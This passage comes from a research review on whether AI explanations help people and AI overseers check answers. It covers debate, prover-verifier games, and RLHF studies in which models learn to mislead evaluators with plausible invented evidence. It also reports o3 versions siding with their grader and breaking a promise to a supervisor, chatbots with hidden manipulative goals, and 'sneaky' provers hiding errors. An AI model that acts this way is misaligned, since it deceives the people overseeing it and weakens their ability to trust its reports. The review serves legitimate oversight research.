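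In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, people followed wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. An explanation made them follow wrong answers less often in hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to read. In a separate study, people followed wrong answers less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

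Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalized this, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If a system says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws one, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the drawn route to a three-colouring of a map, which is hard to find but easy to check. In this report's terms, such explanations help because they are also certificates.

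Whether an explanation helps an overseer check an answer depends more on the kind of task than on the form of the explanation. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a reliable encyclopedia, the highlight is enough to verify the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the rest of the review may still be negative. A route drawn through a maze can confirm that there is a way out but can't rule one out, since a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. If the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld predict that showing a route to the recommended exit won't help much, but that showing the shortest routes to all three will.

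Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where they thought it did, people with explanations beat both people alone and AI systems alone. In 21 of the others, people with explanations did not beat both, and in the remaining three, people did well but may not have needed the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published. Studies from 2026 provide a better test.

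### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Many current models produce a long *reasoning trace*, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Users often read the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be accurate. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces and other explanations help people who can't easily solve the problem themselves.

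The participants had finished high school and judged answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

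| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument produced the highest false acceptance rate and the two-sided explanation the lowest. But people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was the same as that of people who saw two-sided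 explanations. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw no explanation.

Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper imply slightly different false acceptance rates, about 53% with no explanation and 55% with the trace, which reverses the order of those two groups.

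The results also depend on the measure. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. By that measure, the group with no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, and the other four ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%. One-sided arguments therefore look helpful when judged by how far an accepted answer can be trusted, but harmful when judged by how many wrong answers overseers accept.

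People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the system reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged only 55.8% of the answers correctly in the first case, compared with 66.7% in the second. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer. Still, finding a trace unhelpful seems to have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with such traces were wrong.

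An overseer in ordinary use would see far fewer wrong answers than these participants did. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. With two-sided explanations, about 3.5% of the answers they accept would be wrong, compared with 5% if they accepted everything, but they would reject almost a third of the right answers. That might be worthwhile for a suspected blood clot but not for a restaurant recommendation. People would probably become less suspicious if they rarely saw an error, which would change both acceptance rates.

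Palod and colleagues based their idea of arguing both sides on a 2024 paper by Chenglei Si and others, which found that language models help people check whether claims are true, except when the models are "convincingly wrong". A contrasting argument is meant to help in those cases.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of seeing an AI system's answer from the effect of seeing its explanation. They gave 27 people puzzles in which a pattern of abstract figures has one panel missing. Participants chose a panel, then saw the system's choice and could change their answer. They then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the system.

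| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Seeing the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

A second experiment with 100 people compared several kinds of help on similar puzzles, using a system that was right six times out of ten. Every kind of help raised accuracy well above the 24.6% that people managed alone, but none was significantly better than showing only the system's answer. People corrected 16.2% of the system's mistakes when they saw a written rationale and 37.5% when they saw the probability the system gave to each option, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

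The results were very different with logic questions from the LSAT. Eighty people each answered ten questions, again with a system that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
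| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI-written explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, and the people who saw them were the only group that did better than the system alone. People who saw only the answer would have scored higher if they had followed it every time. Even the best group left more than half of the system's mistakes uncorrected.

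Each group had only 20 people, and nobody answered the questions without AI help, so the experiment doesn't show that people with explanations did better than they would have done alone. But a gain of 24 points is too large to dismiss. One likely reason the result differs from the puzzles is that an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the passage. To check a description of how shapes change across a grid, the reader first has to turn it back into a picture.

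This doesn't explain why the experts' explanations did so much less. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal's earlier study, and readers rated them less clear than the AI-written ones (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4). Perhaps the AI system's explanations were easier to follow. They may also have made wrong answers easier to spot, since a model justifying a wrong answer to a logic question may have to misread the passage somewhere.

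### Explanations written to persuade

More persuasive explanations might do harm, even if clearer ones can help. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class, or whether people earned more than a certain amount. A typical case was a 17-year-old who studied five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and wanted to go to university. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

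None of the explanations changed accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Extreme persuasion raised reliance less and slowed people down, perhaps because they found it suspicious. An AI system can therefore make people overlook its errors without writing manipulatively, because a calm, sensible account of why a student will probably pass is just as easy to write when the student is going to fail.

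An explanation may also lead people to check the evidence less. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people judged claims with help from an AI fact-checker and could open the underlying evidence whenever they wanted. They used the evidence in every condition, but less often when they had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Nguyen suggests that people stop inquiring once a matter seems clear, and this result supports that suggestion more directly than the laboratory studies of insight do. Checking less isn't necessarily a mistake, since a good explanation should save some work, but it is dangerous when the explanation is wrong and doesn't seem flawed.

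### AI overseers that reject correct work

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another, and explanations can affect these overseers differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations. In one task, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The overseer sees four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong, one of the excerpts shows why. For example, a customer might complain about an $80 meal for two.

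The researchers kept all of this the same and changed only the explanation of how the recommendation was reached. This ranged from no explanation, through a four-step summary, to a detailed walkthrough. The walkthrough included a claim that every requirement had been verified, which was false when the recommendation was wrong.

The overseers caught between 99% and 100% of the errors however elaborate the account was, and nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But they also rejected more of the *correct* recommendations, 60% with a detailed account compared with 39% with none. The model Qwen3-Next's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two models from Anthropic's Claude Opus family barely changed.

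These figures come from a version of the task in which the excerpts didn't include the restaurant's name. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer objected that it couldn't identify the restaurant. Adding the name eliminated that objection and reduced wrongful rejections considerably, but the three susceptible models still rejected more correct work as the account grew longer. They seemed to treat each claim of having checked something as another claim that needed proof, and a lack of proof as an error.

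If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a detailed account helps overseers catch about seven more errors but leads them to reject about 105 more correct recommendations. It is worth having only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The experiment also made errors easy to find, because the evidence against a bad recommendation was always in view. A detailed account could still mislead an overseer about an error that the evidence doesn't reveal.

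### Does an explanation help only if it allows checking?

Many of these results fit Fok and Weld's thesis. Nobody can verify from a paragraph of text that a student will pass a class, and explanations of such predictions didn't improve accuracy. A heatmap of a visual puzzle shows the parts of the puzzle the system relied on, but an overseer can't use it to check whether the answer completes the pattern. When each excerpt named the restaurant, the AI overseers could check a recommendation against the evidence, and they made fewer mistakes.

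The LSAT result is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's thesis. They had cited Bansal's study to class written rationales for LSAT questions as explanations that don't allow verification, but Cohen and colleagues then found a large benefit from rationales for the same kind of question. Fok and Weld could plausibly reply that these rationales were better and did allow readers to check the answer, since they describe verification as a matter of degree. But if researchers decide whether an explanation allows checking only after seeing whether it helped, no result could disprove the thesis. To test it, they would have to measure beforehand how much effort checking takes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did by making the mazes harder and the explanations easier to read.

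For the exam problems, Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't verify the answers, yet the traces seem to have helped them somewhat. Readers may have checked the few steps they understood, or noticed signs of trouble, such as a trace that wandered or contradicted itself. These signs help only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations, whereas a route through a maze is just as easy to check even if the system that drew it is deceptive.

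So the thesis seems right about what makes an explanation safe to rely on, but too strong as a claim about what can help. It also shouldn't be a claim about whole kinds of tasks, since two sets of rationales for the same kind of LSAT question had very different effects.

### One model arguing for one answer

In most of these studies, the system was meant to answer correctly and sometimes failed. Researchers have also told models to argue for wrong answers. In *consultancy*, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a comparison for debate, researchers assign a model an answer to argue for. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the overseer can often ask the model questions.

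In their experiment the experts could see a passage of text that the judge could not. Judges did better after debates than after consultancies, and Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage for debate between language models, and judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which stronger consultants instead made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

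This is the clearest evidence that a better explainer can make an overseer worse at judging answers. However, consultancy is an artificially harsh comparison, because a model that can choose its answer will usually argue for one supported by the information it has. In 2024, Fabien Roger therefore proposed *open consultancy*, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for.

In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden goal. Chatbots with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second, weaker model monitored the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation. The warnings also made people somewhat less likely to follow good advice from honest chatbots.

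### Debate in front of people and AI models

The theory of debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, and experiments with human judges give it some support. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a study in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among those who read debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who talked to a consultant. The largest drop, from 65.5% to 52.6%, was among people who started with mainstream beliefs and talked to a consultant who disagreed with them.

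*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested participants on less familiar topics, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies.

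These groups started at different levels of accuracy, which weakens the comparison. One starting score, 41.3%, was below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The debate group still finished about nine points ahead, but its final accuracy was only 57.6%. Unlike in the visual puzzles, people's confidence was somewhat useful for identifying correct judgements. When Carro and colleagues combined this group with participants who later discussed the debate, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. Combining several people's votes also improved accuracy, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not.

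The same debates were much less useful to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already knows most of the answers can gain little from a debate and may be persuaded to abandon some correct answers.

Earlier results with AI judges were also mixed. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate had little advantage when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's earlier success may therefore have come partly from debaters quoting the hidden passage, which gave judges new evidence rather than a better way to evaluate arguments.

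In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps judges who can already see the whole problem. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged the solution. In open consultancy, the strong model defended its solution. In debate, a critic also reviewed the solution and could agree or disagree with it.

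The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. Judges in those pairs accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than in consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

The pairs that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might offer an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work out what the program does with it. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, judges did their own checking in 82% of their correct verdicts after consultancies but in only 31% after debates, where they summarised the disagreement instead of settling it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether these conditions matter in themselves or are just signs of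 more capable models.

Longer debates didn't help. The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and further exchanges rarely changed the verdict. A single critique resembles the two-sided explanations in Palod's study but is more informative. A two-sided explanation always includes an argument against the answer, even when the answer is right, so the reader learns nothing from the fact that there is an objection. A critic that is free to agree objects mainly when it identifies a possible error, and the overseer can check a specific objection, such as a failing input.

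## Training models to convince and training them to be checkable

A critic helps an overseer after a model has written its answer. Developers can also influence how the model writes through what they reward during training. Researchers have tried rewarding answers that people approve of, which may teach the model to be convincing, and rewarding correct answers that a weak checker can reliably tell from wrong ones, which may teach it to write arguments that are easier to check.

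### Why approval can reward a convincing mistake

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. An answer's correctness affects this training only to the extent that raters notice it.

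Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 hard questions right. Raters approve 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, because its arguments for wrong answers are often muddled, so it gets 60 approvals. If the model learns to argue for its wrong answers well enough that raters approve 70% of them, it gets 80 approvals without answering any more questions correctly. To reach 80 by being right more often, it would have to correct about 33 of its 50 wrong answers. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

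Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

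For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The last two columns of the table give the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

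| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models hardly became more accurate. This happened even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

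The evaluators' comments suggest that RLHF made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented evidence, including made-up statistics, more plausible. Before RLHF, these arguments sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The wrong programs also seem to have become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. The programs could pass all of these while failing more of the benchmark's tests than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people much less often.

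### Problems with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe serious problems they found in the code for this work, which they had planned to build on. The passages in the reading task average about 5,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, but the training code cut them off after roughly 480. An AI model compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86–88% of the questions had become impossible to answer. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, it could reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the story.

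In these conditions, the model had little to gain from trying to be accurate. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the experiment by showing both models the full passage, which required a newer model that could handle longer texts, and by having the model reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

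To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues went back to shortening the passages and hiding the story from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the written reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and accuracy didn't fall. This contradicts their summary, which blames the reward hacking in the original study entirely on missing information. The model could also have become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues had measured. Nobody has repeated the part of the original study in which people judged the answers.

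Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid raters. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't run a corrected version of that task, so its 18.3-point rise is in less doubt than the 24.1-point one.

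The original authors told Chandna and colleagues that the limits were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. The original paper's first author pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges couldn't read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the limits. The original authors' defence is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for a hurried person. It is less convincing for the model being trained, because a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide most of the story from it.

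The bugs don't change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, but they make it uncertain how often normal training would produce such a model. The accidental setup resembles one important case, in which an overseer can't check an answer and has to judge the argument by how it sounds. But a capable AI system in that case might well be able to produce the right answer, which this model usually couldn't do.

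### Models that side with their grader

More generally, a model might also learn from training to do whatever it expects will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automatic *grader* scores each output.

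A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader usually behaves just like one whose goal is to help its users, because the grader usually rewards helpful behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewarded, say, single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy then used single quotation marks much more often than the second, the model was following the grader.

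Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average over 14 coding tests. The trend was clear for short programming tasks but mixed for longer, more realistic ones. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if they had described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

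These versions of o3 were never released, and the researchers had planted the models' beliefs about the grader, so the percentages don't show how often a finished product would break a promise. The study also didn't test explanations, but if a model writes those for the grader too, we can expect them to be sound only where the grader can tell sound explanations from unsound ones. Developers can respond by improving the grader, for example by training it against a model that tries to fool it.

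### The prover-verifier game

Developers could avoid asking for anyone's approval by rewarding only correct final answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The model became accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained this way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that current reasoning models may have the same problem, because their training relies heavily on outcome rewards and may no longer encourage readable reasoning.

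Kirchner and colleagues wanted the model to keep its *legibility*, meaning how easily a weaker reader can check its written reasoning. They adapted a game that Cem Anil and others had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The game goes in rounds:

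1. The researchers collect right and wrong solutions from the prover and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They then train the prover in two roles. In the *helpful* role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add solutions from both roles to the collection and train a fresh verifier on it.
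4. A fresh copy of the prover plays against the new verifier, and so on for several rounds.

The sneaky solutions show why the rounds matter. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the wrong number from the problem, so a verifier that had learned only to check arithmetic would miss the error.

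With one version of the reward, the two provers developed different styles. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier could then do well by recognising which prover had written a solution, without checking the mathematics. The version they preferred gave a flat penalty to any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average, whichever role the prover was playing. In the first round of training with that version, a tiny model could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

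The relative size of the two models also matters. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and led to poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles, in which the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. This resembles training on approval, and it failed as critics of RLHF would expect: in the early rounds, the prover's accuracy fell below 20% if training went on long enough. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally delayed the collapse, and some of the larger verifiers eventually prevented it for as long as the researchers kept training. So a model trained only to convince can become very inaccurate even when the checker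 is given the whole problem, which the reward model in Wen's reading task was not.

In theory, a stable outcome of the game with roles gives both completeness and soundness, but the proof assumes provers that can produce any possible solution. In the experiments, the verifier only had to withstand attacks from the provers that the researchers trained, so its robustness is much weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof.

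### How people judged the solutions

The main human study involved 75 paid contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 usable judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds than in earlier ones. This is encouraging because the prover was trained only against a small model, with no human feedback on how readable its solutions were.

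However, people judged the model's solutions only about as accurately at the end of the game as before it began. The game therefore preserved the solutions' legibility while the model became better at mathematics, but didn't increase it. The wrong solutions in this study were also the helpful prover's own mistakes, which are easier to spot than errors that a model has hidden on purpose.

People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, which suggests tricks that fool a small model also fool people. But this result comes from a ten-person pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so their accuracy may have fallen because they grew tired or careless.

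Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. The model that played the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how the answers are checked. If a program can check every final answer, the more accurate model's extra 20 points don't make it less safe. If a person has to decide which answers to trust, some of the extra right answers may be of little use, because the person can't tell them from the wrong ones.

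The method also needs problems with known answers for training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a similar alternation for written mathematical proofs, where checking the final answer isn't enough. The developers improved a verifier, used it to train a model that writes proofs, and then used more computing power to label harder proofs for the next verifier. They also had to check the verifier's criticisms, because it sometimes invented flaws. However, they aimed to produce better proofs, not to make proofs easier for weaker readers to check.

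### Solving first and translating afterwards

The legibility tax may arise because a model works out its answer in the same text that the game requires to be easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. They also worried that pressure to make the original reasoning look good could teach a model to hide its intentions.

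Kim and Lee (2026) tried this on school mathematics in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a *solver* only to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. A *translator* learned to rewrite the solver's solutions to be convincing to a smaller verifier while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator, given the true answer so it could avoid it, wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier trained on solutions from both translators.

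| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less certain, because Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and their version of the game lost far more accuracy than Kirchner's. They mention that the ordinary game may also lose accuracy because its prover has no space to reason before it writes its proof. If so, giving the prover that space might help without a separate translator.

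Kim and Lee did not test the translations on human readers, so it is also unclear whether people find them more legible. They observed that the text became shorter and more structured during training. This might help readers, but it might also remove warning signs, such as rambling, that could have made them distrust a wrong solution. About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator had to keep those answers too. Training penalised the translator for making wrong answers especially convincing, but the translator had no answer key and would have had to spot the errors itself.

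Kim and Lee call a translator *faithful* if its final answer matches the solver's. This definition doesn't require the translation to describe how the solver found the answer, so a translator could discard the solver's reasoning, invent a neat derivation of the same answer and still count as perfectly faithful. An overseer who wants to know how the system works would also need the original reasoning. One advantage of this method is that it leaves that reasoning unchanged.

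### Whether checkable text explains anything

Kirchner and colleagues instructed their prover to write a detailed explanation that would "maximize their understanding of the problem". The reward did not measure understanding. It depended on whether the answer was right, which role the prover was playing and how highly the verifier scored the solution. Their stated aim was legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, and they distinguish this from an account of the model's reasoning. They argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

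The two proofs about sums of two squares show how the game might favour the less explanatory text. A verifier limited to school algebra can check the expansion but not the norm proof, so the game would probably reward the expansion.

Text that is easy to follow line by line may not be easy to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be coherent line by line and still omit critical steps that only a strong model can fill in. It also criticises earlier definitions of legibility that depend on strong AI judges, which may not notice these gaps.

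The game also does not turn the model's solutions into certificates. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used prover-verifier games as a training method. A solution from Kirchner's helpful prover, unlike a self-proving model's accepted answer, is therefore not guaranteed to be correct.

### Rewarding explanations that teach

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, came closer to rewarding understanding. They gave a teacher model a problem and its solution and asked it to write an explanation connecting the two. They then gave the explanation to a student model and rewarded the teacher more the more likely the student was to produce the correct solution.

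With this reward alone, the teacher could simply state the solution, and the student would repeat it without having learned a method. Cetin and colleagues therefore added a penalty for steps that the student would be unlikely to predict from only the problem and the explanation so far. The penalty applies when the teacher suddenly announces the answer, because a student that doesn't know the answer wouldn't predict it there.

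They then trained new students on the teacher's explanations of about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, and tested them on other problems. They compared these students with others trained on the edited reasoning of much larger models. The table shows the results for students with 7 billion parameters, the same size as the teacher.

| What the student learned from | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
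|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Edited reasoning of larger models | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| The teacher's explanations | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% |

AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the last two rows differ by a single problem. The gap is wider on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even though the teacher was trained only on mathematics and programming. The teacher's explanations also worked slightly better for students with 32 billion parameters. The result is notable because a small teacher could match or beat much larger models.

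Since the students solved new problems, they had learned more than a list of answers. But they are language models trained on thousands of explanations, which is very different from a person reading one. The researchers always gave the teacher the correct solution, so they didn't test whether it would explain a wrong one just as smoothly. Because the teacher writes its explanation after seeing the solution, the explanation can't be a record of how anyone found it.

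None of these teams tested whether people could do anything new after reading a model's output. An experiment could recruit people who can't yet solve a certain kind of problem and show them correct solutions to a few examples. One group would read solutions from a model trained only for correctness, another from a model trained with the prover-verifier game, and a third from a teacher like Cetin's. A fourth would see only the final answers. After equal reading time, the researchers would take the solutions away and set new problems, including some where a changed premise makes the method fail. They would test everyone again two weeks later. Kirchner's school problems would be too easy for this, because most adults already know how to solve them.

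The same people should also judge a separate set of right and wrong solutions written by the model they had learned from. If readers of the game's solutions judged these well but did no better on new problems than people who had seen only answers, the game would have made text checkable without conveying much understanding. If they did better at both, training for checkability would have a benefit that its reward doesn't measure.

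Using people's scores on new problems as the reward would be slow and expensive, so a student model is an attractive substitute. Before relying on one, researchers could rank several explanations of the same problem by how much they help the student model, then check whether people learn most from the same ones.

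## How much simplified accounts of a model leave out

A teacher model's explanation can help a student solve new problems without revealing anything about how the teacher works. An overseer who wants to stop checking every output needs an account of the system itself. That account is almost always a *lossy explanation*, which leaves something out because it is simpler than what it explains. A complete description of a large model would list its billions of numerical settings, and nobody would learn much from reading it.

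### A nearly perfect account that misses every dangerous case

Suppose an AI system approves or blocks prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies. Researchers sum up its behaviour in one rule: it blocks any dose that is unsafe for the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and approves the rest. They check the rule against the system's decisions on a million prescriptions, and it matches 999,000 of them, or 99.9%.

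In 900 of the 1,000 disagreements, the system blocked a harmless prescription, and in the other 100 it approved an overdose. Those 100 approvals are the only dangerous decisions in the million, and the rule is wrong about every one. An overseer who relies on the rule will conclude that the system never approves an overdose.

Spot checks probably won't correct this. An overseer who compares the rule with the system on 1,000 random prescriptions has a 37% chance of finding no disagreement and a 90% chance of finding no overdose.

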